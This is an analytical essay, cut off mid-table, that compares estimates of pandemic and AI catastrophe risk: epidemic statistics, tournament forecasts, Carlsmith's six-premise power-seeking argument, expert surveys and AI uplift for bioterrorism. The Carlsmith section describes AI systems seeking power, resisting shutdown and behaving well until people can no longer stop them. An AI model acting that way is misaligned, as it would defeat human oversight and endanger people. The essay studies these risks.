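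In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fits at least as well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. Very large epidemics are still much more common than under an ordinary bell curve, but the probability falls faster and faster as the toll rises, and the average toll is finite.

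Corral generated artificial sets of 72 epidemics from a log-normal distribution and ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on them. The results looked the same as those for the real data, so the tests cannot distinguish a log-normal distribution from a power law. A more powerful test favours the log-normal for the full list but finds the power law an acceptable fit for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 360,000 deaths. However, a power law also fits the largest values in artificial log-normal data, on average the top 23. A true power law would also give a stable exponent, but Corral's estimate changes from −0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to −0.45 for those above 360,000 and below −1 for the very largest.

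The list of epidemics is a bigger problem than the choice of curve. It includes only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years since 2000. Corral found ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that are missing from it. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by removing up to seven epidemics at random, but that cannot correct for the missing epidemics, because small and distant ones are the most likely to be left out.

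Corral nevertheless thinks a power law is plausible in theory. An epidemic dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and it grows until something stops it if the average is above one. When the average is exactly one, a simple model of contagion produces a power law with an exponent of −0.5. Large epidemics may tend towards an average of one, because people take precautions until the spread slows. The data neither establish nor refute the power law.

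The dispute matters much more for larger death tolls. Corral's two fitted curves differ by a factor of about 2 on the chance that an epidemic from the list kills more than 80 million people, about 6 for 800 million, and about 23 for the whole world population. Even the log-normal gives an expected final toll of 109 million for an epidemic that has already killed a million people, although more than half of that comes from impossible death tolls larger than the world population.

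### A pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity

Either curve can be used to answer the XPT's question about a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, because several such events have happened. The table converts each estimate to a probability for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, assuming a constant annual risk.

| Source | Chance per year | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
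| Base rates that XPT teams used most | 0.3–0.35% | 21–24% |
| Marani and colleagues, intensity of 1918 | 0.25% | 18% |
| Madhav and colleagues, over 80 million deaths | 0.8% | 47% |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.047% | 3.6% |
| XPT biorisk experts | 0.11% | 8.1% |

Marani and colleagues measure deaths per year, whereas the XPT counts deaths over five years, so the events don't match exactly. A pandemic that kills 1% of humanity has an intensity of 10 deaths per thousand people per year if it lasts one year, and 2 if it lasts five. Marani and colleagues' curve gives a probability of about 12% by 2100 for the fast pandemic and 34% for the slow one, so the 18% is a reasonable middle value.

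The simulation covers fewer diseases than the XPT question. It leaves out bacteria, insect-borne diseases, laboratory accidents and unknown viruses, so Madhav and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. But it counts all the deaths in a pandemic, even if the pandemic lasts longer than five years. That should make little difference for influenza and coronaviruses, since the simulation stops before a virus settles into a permanent seasonal pattern. Matching the XPT definition more closely would probably raise the 47%, so differences in definition do not explain why the forecasters' estimates were so low.

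The historical base rate is less certain than the narrow range in the table suggests. In Cirillo and Taleb's list, six epidemics probably killed more than 1% of humanity within five years: the Antonine plague, the plague of Justinian, the Black Death, two epidemics in sixteenth-century Mexico and the 1918 influenza. Six in about 2,450 years is 0.24% a year, or a 17% chance of another by 2100. Counting only the three after 1500 gives 0.58% a year, or 36% by 2100. Williams reports that one XPT team argued that many of the worst epidemics happened when a disease reached people with no immunity to it, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that this is less likely in a connected world. Excluding the Mexican smallpox epidemic of 1520 for that reason lowers the 36% to 26%.

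*The Extinction Tournament* treats this as an easy question that both groups got right. Lowering the base rate to account for better medicine may well be correct, but the size of the adjustment needs more support. If severity follows Marani and colleagues' curve, medicine and public health would have to cut deaths in every epidemic by a factor of about 13 to bring 0.3% a year down to the superforecasters' figure, but only by a factor of four to bring it down to the experts' median.

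Covid gives a rough idea of how much public health measures can reduce pandemic deaths. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which uncontrolled spread would have caused up to eight times as many deaths in some countries. If deaths were cut eightfold everywhere, pandemics above the 1% threshold would be about 4.4 times rarer, and the chance of one by 2100 would fall to about 5%, between the two XPT medians. This assumption is generous because eight is the top of the range and many countries have weaker health systems. But the eightfold figure mainly reflects restrictions and contact tracing, and fast vaccines could reduce deaths further. XPT participants expected vaccine development to keep getting faster.

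Most reasons for a higher estimate concern how often outbreaks start and how fast they spread. Nearly all modern pandemics began with an animal virus infecting people, and Madhav and colleagues cite evidence that such infections are becoming more frequent as people clear forests and farm more animals. Travel gives health officials less time to respond. In 2003 one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten other people with SARS, a dangerous coronavirus, and six of them flew to five countries. Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto had outbreaks within days of Hong Kong's first reported case. Several XPT teams added that ageing populations are more vulnerable.

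Marani and colleagues consider the possibility that the outbreak rate will triple over the coming decades, which would roughly triple the annual risk. With the eightfold cut in deaths, the risk by 2100 would then be about 15%. Deaths per epidemic would have to fall about sixtyfold to bring it down to the superforecasters' 3.6%.

The simulation includes vaccines and other countermeasures and still gives a higher risk than the historical record. Either the dangers have grown faster than medicine has improved, or the model starts too many severe pandemics. The past century is too short to settle the question. No pandemic since 1920 has killed 1% of humanity within five years, but even at the simulation's rate, there is a 45% chance of a century without one. At the superforecasters' rate the chance is 95%, so the absence of such a pandemic favours their estimate by only about two to one.

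Given the calculations above, a figure between roughly 5% and 20% is easier to defend than either 3.6% or 47%. The lower end assumes that the whole world can respond as well as the most successful countries did to Covid, and the upper end assumes that better medicine offsets more frequent outbreaks.

### Catastrophe and extinction

Only one or two natural pandemics have met the 10% threshold for a catastrophe. Cirillo and Taleb's estimates imply that the plague of Justinian killed about 29% of the world's people in two years. The Black Death killed about 35%, but over two decades, and the underlying estimates range from 19% to 51%. One or two such events in 2,450 years would imply a 3–6% chance by 2100, while the XPT medians were about 1% for both groups. The forecasts were again well below the historical rate, though that rate is based on less evidence here.

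The two methods also give different probabilities for a pandemic this large. Extending Marani and colleagues' curve to a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity over three years gives a probability of about 5% by 2100. In the simulation, the probability falls much faster with size among the largest pandemics. Doubling the deaths from 110 to 220 million cuts the annual chance from 0.5% to 0.1%, whereas a power law with an exponent of −0.71 would cut it only to 0.3%. If that steep decline continues up to 800 million deaths, a catastrophe is far less likely than the historical curve implies.

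The same historical curve gives about a 0.5% chance by 2100 of a pandemic that kills people at a rate that would wipe out humanity in one year. This is about 270 times the superforecasters' median for extinction from a natural pathogen. The 0.5% is not credible, because no recorded epidemic came close to that rate. The curve has no upper limit, and it doesn't account for remote communities or natural immunity.

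Counting past human extinctions doesn't help either, because nobody would have survived to record one. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance every year that a plague kills everyone. After 2,000 years, about 135 of them still have people. On another 1,000 planets, where the annual chance is one in a million, about 998 still have people. Historians on all the surviving planets find no extinction in their records, so they can't use its absence to tell which kind of planet they live on.

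One reply is that being alive is evidence of living on a safer planet, because the safe planets have about seven times as many survivors. Philosophers disagree about whether people may reason from their own existence this way. The problem is much smaller for events that leave many survivors, such as the Black Death. It largely disappears for evidence that does not depend on human survival, such as how often disease has wiped out other mammals.

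Without data, estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on a person's starting assumptions. *Exaggerating the risks*, a critique of Ord's chapter on biological threats, objects to his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. It argues that most kinds of event carry an existential risk of 1 in 10 billion or less, so Ord needs a positive argument for a figure as high as his. Past plagues provide little support for it, since even the worst left most of humanity alive. But the absence of an extinction-level plague from the record doesn't show that the probability is as low as 1 in 10 billion either.

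### Engineered pathogens

Neither Marani and colleagues' historical study nor Madhav and colleagues' simulation estimates the risk from engineered pathogens. The historical study's severity data end in 1945, before genetic engineering existed, and the simulation leaves out deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents. Biologists have been able to alter the genes of microbes for about 50 years, and no altered pathogen has caused a major pandemic. By itself, that is weak evidence that the risk is low, because even a constant risk of 6% a year would leave about a 5% chance of seeing no such pandemic in 50 years. The risk has also not been constant, since the technology has become cheaper and more capable.

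Both XPT groups thought an engineered pathogen slightly more likely than a natural one to kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Williams reports medians of 4% for superforecasters and 10.25% for biorisk experts. For most questions about biological weapons, the teams started from a base rate of zero, because they counted only attacks that had caused the specified number of deaths. The main exception was attacks by states with more than 1,000 deaths, where they could cite Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War.

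The forecasters then had to judge how hard it is to make a sufficiently deadly and contagious pathogen, and how likely someone is to use it. Most teams expected making one to become easier, and several forecasters thought creating such a pathogen would be easier than stopping it. Sceptics replied that biological weapons are expensive to develop and impossible to aim, so a government has little reason to choose them over bombs. This argument is much weaker for a group that wants to kill as many people as possible, or for a state without nuclear weapons that wants a deterrent. Some forecasters also thought technology might eventually let attackers target a particular population or make their own people immune.

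## How AI catastrophe probabilities are estimated

No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale of a major epidemic, so forecasters have no direct base rate. They either use the base rate of something that seems similar, or break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Harford quotes the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

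### What to compare AI with

A reference class is the group of past cases used to calculate a base rate. One candidate for AI is earlier technology, none of which has caused human extinction. If something has not happened in n cases, and the forecaster began with no idea how common it is, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next case. Counting 20 transformative technologies, such as the steam engine and nuclear power, gives 4.5% for the next one, while counting 1,000 inventions gives 0.1%. Both XPT medians for extinction from AI fall between these two figures, so the fact that no earlier technology has caused extinction does little to settle the disagreement.

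AI may also not belong in this class. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to avoid being cleaned up. An AI system that makes plans might try to gain money, computing power and influence, because they are useful for almost any goal. It might also resist being switched off, because it could not then reach its goal. If AI can work against the people trying to contain it, the safety record of machines that could not do so is weak evidence that AI will be safe.

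A rival reference class is the arrival of a more capable species. Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on human decisions, and some people attribute this to human intelligence. By the same reasoning, humans should be wary of building anything much more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Human dominance may owe as much to culture and technology as to intelligence, since an untaught person living alone would fare worse than a chimpanzee in many places. Most importantly, people choose how to train AI systems, whereas chimpanzees could not influence how humans evolved.

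The species comparison doesn't give a usable frequency either, because humans are the only example of a species with this much control over the others. It also fits a loss of control better than extinction, since chimpanzees have survived even though humans have far more power than they do.

Forecasters could instead extrapolate from smaller AI accidents, as epidemiologists do from smaller epidemics, but the result would be far below experts' own estimates of catastrophe. In the May and June 2026 wave of LEAP, the survey of AI experts and superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. A catastrophe would kill at least 16 million times as many people as the 50-death threshold. If AI disasters became rarer with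 size at the rate that Marani and colleagues found for epidemics, the experts' 62% would imply about a 1 in 130,000 chance of catastrophe by 2050. The experts' median was 2%, more than 2,000 times as high. They evidently don't see an AI catastrophe as just a very large accident, so estimating its probability requires an account of how else it might happen.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave such an account and put a probability on each step. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) AI systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people.

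Each premise in the argument assumes that all the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of the six conditional probabilities:

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5).

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters in September 2022 to review the report and answer the same questions. Ten of them had some expertise in AI. The reviewers worked alone at first, then debated the premises online with other superforecasters, and the group finalized its median estimates in May 2023.

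| Premise (all by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, product so far | Superforecasters, product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
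| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.52% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.21% |

Carlsmith gives the third premise 40% because he sees reasons both for and against it. Developers select AI systems for how well they behave on measurable tests, without directly choosing or understanding their objectives, so a system could pass the tests and still have goals that nobody wanted. On the other hand, training might remove most power-seeking fairly easily, and a system that hides its intentions must care about being released and avoid detection. He gives the fourth premise a higher probability, 65%, because he assumes at that stage that safe systems are much harder to build and that there is strong pressure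 to build something. Some companies or governments would probably take the risk, and others might follow to avoid falling behind.

The superforecasters' combined probability for the first three premises is twice as high as Carlsmith's, but the two totals are close after the fourth premise. Both thought there was at least a one-in-ten chance that AI systems would seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

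Almost all of the disagreement is about what happens next. The largest part concerns the fifth premise, whether people would fail to regain control after an extremely costly failure. That premise alone accounts for a factor of 8 in the roughly 25-fold difference between the final products. If the superforecasters had used Carlsmith's probability for it and kept their own for the other premises, their product would have been 1.7%.

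Carlsmith gives reasons why people might or might not prevent an AI catastrophe. An early disaster could lead to product recalls, new laws and international bans, and people have held back from dangerous technologies before. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and nuclear weapons have spread less than Carlsmith would have predicted in 1950. But AI might improve too quickly for governments to learn from early failures, especially if AI systems do much of the research. Safer systems might also cost more or do less, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. And a system with long-term goals could behave well for years after its release, until people could no longer stop it.

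The sixth premise differs from the others because it depends on what makes a future good. Someone who expects AI systems to create a worthwhile civilisation of their own can give this premise a low probability even if they don't expect humans to keep control. Anyone interested only in the loss of control can stop at the fifth premise, where the figures are 5.4% and 0.52%.

The superforecasters also disagreed strongly among themselves. In the first round, their answers to the fifth premise ran from zero to 70%, and their overall estimates from nearly zero to 15%. The final median of 5% for the fifth premise doesn't show this disagreement, so the table seems to place the dispute between Carlsmith and the group, when much of it was within the group.

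Carlsmith's own estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending on mood and on which considerations were most vivid at the time. Combining low or high values for every premise gave results from about 1% to 40%. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied, small errors compound. If the right figure for each premise were a fifth lower, the total would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but did not publish new figures for the report's six premises.

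Recent AI progress affects the first two premises most directly. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI development and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected slower progress. Even if the first two premises were certain, Carlsmith's total would rise only to 9.9% and the superforecasters' to 0.29%. The gap would widen slightly, because the superforecasters had already given those premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith had. Fast progress could narrow the gap only by changing the superforecasters' minds about the later premises, for example by convincing them that governments would have too little time to react.

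### Does a chain of premises make the estimate too low?

Multiplying the probabilities of six premises can produce a small answer for reasons unrelated to the risk, because many people hesitate to give anything a probability above 90%. If six premises were all practically certain and a cautious forecaster gave each one 90%, the product would be 53%. With 20 such premises it would be 12%, so the result depends on how finely someone has divided the argument.

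People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true and to adjust the later ones fully. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of three bad events has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each event is then 50% likely overall, and someone who treats them as unrelated would multiply the three 50% chances and get 12.5%. But once the first event has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second has an 82% chance, and after both have happened, the third has an 89% chance. The correct product is about 36%, almost three times as high.

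Carlsmith acknowledges both problems but replies that a direct forecast has its own bias. Some outcomes require many things to go wrong, and a single question such as "Will AI destroy humanity?" makes those requirements easy to overlook. As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises: that APS systems become possible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and that the unsafe ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). The product is again about 5%. The match is only weakly reassuring, since Carlsmith was used to thinking in six steps and deliberately kept the answers consistent.

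The superforecasters provide a better test because they also estimated the whole chain directly. Their final direct median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians, which fits the bias the critics describe. In the first round, however, the direct median was 0.3%, below the product of 0.9%. Medians of different questions are a poor guide here, as with the XPT's totals. Most superforecasters' first-round overall figures were close to the products of their own answers, which suggests that they multiplied. There were two clear exceptions. One gave a direct estimate of 5% although their answers multiplied to 0.007%, and the other gave 15% although theirs multiplied to 0.4%. The bias may therefore be large for some people, but correcting it would not bring the group up to Carlsmith's original 5%, since even their direct median was only 1%.

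Another objection is that the chain describes only one route to disaster, so its probability is a lower bound on the risk from AI. Companies might release dangerous systems by accident, or researchers might build them out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Systems that do not meet the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate would still exclude catastrophes without power-seeking AI, including those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. In a milder version of that danger, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. LEAP's experts give this a median probability of about 25% if AI progress is rapid.

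Listing more routes to catastrophe would raise the total probability, but a long list can also mislead. Each route sounds more plausible once it is described in detail, and the probabilities of overlapping routes cannot simply be added. Carlsmith was also concerned more generally that detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and he noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

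The superforecasters' answers to a broader question suggest that the omitted routes and later dates matter. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) will exist by 2070. If it does, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4% from loss of control, more than twice their direct estimate for Carlsmith's chain, though over an extra 130 years.

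### Estimates that depend on the speed of progress

LEAP varied the one assumption that forecasters expected to matter most, instead of collecting a probability for every step. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute also published the experts' median estimates without assuming a scenario, and estimates that four leading AI models made in September 2026.

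| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no scenario assumed | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute's summary breaks these figures down by scenario for experts but not for superforecasters. According to the summary, rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which is true for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the factor is more than 12. The risk also comes earlier in the rapid scenario, with half of the century's total falling before 2050. The implied annual risk drops from about 0.2% before then to about 0.1% afterwards. These experts seem to think the first decades with very capable AI are the most dangerous.

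Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold of a tenth of humanity, and some expected earlier incidents to prompt protective rules. This disagreement is close to the dispute over Carlsmith's fifth premise. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But blocking a release is much easier than regaining control of a system that is already in use and resisting control.

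The AI models' median for 2100 is more than twice the experts' and is also higher than the experts' figure for rapid progress. One possible reason is that the models made their forecasts about three months later, when more evidence of fast progress was available. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Comparing the table's 2% and 10% with the AI experts' 12% in the 2022 tournament does not show that experts have become less worried. The tournament's forecasters had to allow for every speed of progress, whereas each LEAP scenario assumes one. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and that nothing in between is possible. If the forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance in 2022, the overall risk is 4%. If they raise that chance to 75% by 2026, the overall risk doubles to 8%, even though the two conditional figures have not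 changed.

Better safety methods could also lower the risk in both scenarios without changing the overall risk, if rapid progress becomes more likely at the same time. To measure a change, researchers need unconditional answers from the same people at both dates. The unconditional 5% is closer in form to the tournament's 12%, but it comes from a different panel, so the fall from 12% to 5% may be due as much to different respondents as to any change of opinion.

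### A much lower threshold

A few months before LEAP's survey, another large group of AI experts gave probabilities of catastrophe many times higher, for a much nearer date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

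The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from privacy violations to weapons. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities such as deception and designing weapons. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.3%.

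Much of the difference comes from how catastrophe is defined. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, lists the 18 risks at the top and defines a catastrophe further down as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or a severe intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The death threshold in LEAP and the XPT was 800 times as high. The financial threshold is even lower in practice, since Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, would have passed it.

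Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some AI risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage every year. Even the higher threshold may not exclude ordinary crime. LEAP's experts expected Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even with slow AI progress. If losses did not fall from one year to the next, they would total at least $150 billion from 2026 to 2030. Only some of this crime involves AI, but an expert who counted cumulative losses could reasonably expect AI-assisted fraud or hacking to reach the threshold.

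LEAP's question about smaller disasters makes the effect of the threshold clearer, because it used the same threshold of $100 billion, or 50 deaths. Among those who assumed such an event would happen by 2050, the median forecast gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Combining this with the overall probabilities gives about a 16% chance by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters, similar to the higher figures in the MIT study. Superforecasters are usually much less worried than AI specialists, but they can give similar numbers when the threshold is this low.

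Other features of the study probably raised its figures. It reports means rather than medians. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, where they may be especially concerned, and some had volunteered for the survey. The response format may matter too, since someone with no clear opinion who spread the points evenly over five levels would give catastrophe 20%.

The 18 figures also do not show the probability of at least one catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, that probability would be 85%. But the risks overlap. For example, a single AI-assisted attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks overlapped completely, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn readers not to infer a high one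 from the separate estimates.

The experts also estimated each risk on the assumption that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimate for dangerous capabilities then fell to 12%, and the estimate for AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) fell from about 17% to 9%. The estimate for every risk remained at least 5%. These reductions are hard to interpret because the survey did not specify the precautions, so experts may have imagined different ones.

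## Pandemics caused with the help of AI

Forecasters usually give separate figures for pandemics and AI, but one disaster could belong to both categories. For example, four people with little training in biology might use an AI system to help them make a contagious virus, and they would have failed without it. If the virus killed 900 million people within three years, the death toll would be high enough for a catastrophe. A forecaster could count this outbreak as a pandemic, an AI disaster, both or neither.

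### Three counting rules

An outbreak that could not have happened without both a virus and an AI system can be counted in three ways. Counting by direct cause classifies a disaster by what killed people, which was the virus, so the outbreak counts only as a pandemic. Counting by necessary cause classifies a disaster under everything it could not have happened without, so the outbreak counts as both a pandemic and an AI catastrophe. Counting separately puts AI-assisted pandemics in their own category and removes them from the other two.

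To see how much the rule matters, suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 2% from pandemics without AI, 1% from AI-assisted pandemics and 2.5% from AI in other ways.

| Rule | Pandemics | AI | AI-assisted pandemics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 3% | 2.5% | no heading | 5.5% |
| Necessary cause | 3% | 3.5% | no heading | 6.5% |
| Separate heading | 2% | 2.5% | 1% | 5.5% |

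Pandemics are the larger risk if the forecaster counts by direct cause, and AI is the larger risk if the forecaster counts by necessary cause. The forecaster's beliefs are the same in both cases. Counting by necessary cause also makes the sum a percentage point too high, because it includes AI-assisted pandemics twice. (All three sums ignore the small chance of more than one catastrophe.)

Published estimates use different rules for classifying pandemics caused with the help of AI, and the rules are often unstated. Ord and the XPT's organisers both had a category for engineered pathogens, which covers such an outbreak whether or not the attackers used AI. Saeri and colleagues' experts would have counted an AI-assisted outbreak as an AI risk, since one of their categories includes AI that can design weapons. AI companies also see it as an AI risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the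 danger of an AI-assisted pathogen the "biggest private fear" of the industry's leaders. Carlsmith's estimate excludes an outbreak in which the AI system only did what its users wanted, but it would include a virus that an AI system released to gain power for itself.

Adding Ord's figure for engineered pandemics to an AI figure like Saeri and colleagues' counts AI-assisted pandemics twice, while adding a figure for natural pandemics to Carlsmith's leaves them out. The XPT's figures for pandemics and AI catastrophe may overlap by an unknown amount if some participants had AI-assisted pandemics in mind when they forecast AI catastrophe.

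### The 2025 survey

The size of the overlap depends on how much AI increases the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about this, between December 2024 and February 2025 according to TIME. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave conditional forecasts of how high that risk would be if AI had reached each of 13 hypothetical capabilities by early 2026.

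| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar. Individual forecasts vary very widely around the medians, most clearly in a later survey by the same institute. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters almost the same question about 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. But a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as much. Their estimates included laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so some of the 0.3% is unrelated to terrorism.

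Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models private and stop users from getting round the models' restrictions. Companies that sell synthetic genetic material would be legally required to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove about 90% of the added risk. However, TIME reported in July 2025 that no law required the screening, and Axios pointed out a year later that anyone can adapt openly available models in private. The 0.4% is therefore an estimate of what good policy could achieve, not of the current risk.

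### A condition that AI had already met

The troubleshooting test came from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, and consists of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. In April 2025, SecureBio announced that leading AI models did better on it than most specialists. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own expertise. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to their expertise.

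The condition in the survey was harder, because AI had to match the best of five teams of virologists. The institute and SecureBio tested this too and found that o3 had already done it. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, and TIME says that the forecasters did not know the testing was under way. TIME's headline was that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. Written out in full, the argument is:

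1. Without any assumption about AI, the experts put the annual risk at 0.3%.
2. They put it at 1.5% if AI matched the top team by early 2026.
3. AI matched the top team in 2025.
4. The experts have learned nothing else that changes the risk.
5. They should therefore now put the annual risk at 1.5%.

The first two premises are compatible only if the experts thought the condition unlikely. Let E be an epidemic in 2028 and C the condition. Then

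P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C).

If P(E) is 0.3% and P(E given C) is 1.5%, then P(C) cannot be more than 20%, since otherwise the first term alone would exceed 0.3%. This is consistent with their expectation that AI would take until after 2030. (The figures are medians, so the formula need not hold exactly.)

Even if the experts were consistent, the 1.5% could be too high because a test score does not measure laboratory ability. A person can receive excellent advice and still lack the practical skill to follow it, and a 2025 trial found that AI made no significant difference to novices' success at laboratory tasks. Forecasters also don't expect risk to rise in proportion to skill. Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, roughly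 doubling in response to a fivefold difference in success rates.

Forecasters may also have read the condition as a sign of much wider progress. Suppose someone in early 2025 expected one of two futures. If AI improves slowly, it fails the test and the annual risk is 0.2%. If it improves quickly at everything, including coaching people through practical work, it passes the test and the risk is 1.5%. This person would answer 1.5% to the institute's question even if they thought passing the test added nothing to the risk. If a model then passed the test without the other abilities, they would have no reason to raise their estimate all the way to 1.5%.

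The experts' answers suggest that something like this happened. Their median estimate was 1.5% if AI did well on a set of questions, but 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. The difference is small and may be noise, but the second estimate should have been much higher than the first, because enabling non-experts to make a virus is more direct evidence of danger than a test score.

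The fourth premise is also doubtful. An expert who was wrong about the date by five years or more cannot tell why from the result alone. AI may be improving faster than they thought, which is a reason for more concern. Or the test may have been easier for AI than they thought, in which case a high score means less than they had assumed.

Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after SecureBio had published its result, and the median estimate was still 0.3%. Their panel had a different mix of people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone failed to revise an estimate. TIME reported that the institute planned to go back to the original experts, which would be a better check. But if most specialists had accepted the argument above, the median would probably have been much closer to 1.5%.

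If both of the 2025 figures are right, AI would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, making it responsible for about four out of five such epidemics. But counting by necessary cause would be hard, because investigators might never find out whether a particular attacker could have succeeded without AI.

### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can say whether AI increases biological risk without a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, provides such an account for attacks by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti, a researcher at the research organisation GovAI, multiplies six factors to estimate deaths per year:

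- the number of people with enough education and money
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also do it in the real world without anyone stopping them
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release causes an epidemic, meaning more than 10,000 deaths within three years
- the number of deaths if it does.

The first five factors together give the annual probability of an epidemic. In the AI scenario, the share of people with STEM degrees who could make a virus as complex as influenza rises from 1% to 11%. AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory, and nobody adds new safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

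| | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack, Righetti | 89,000 | 981,000 |
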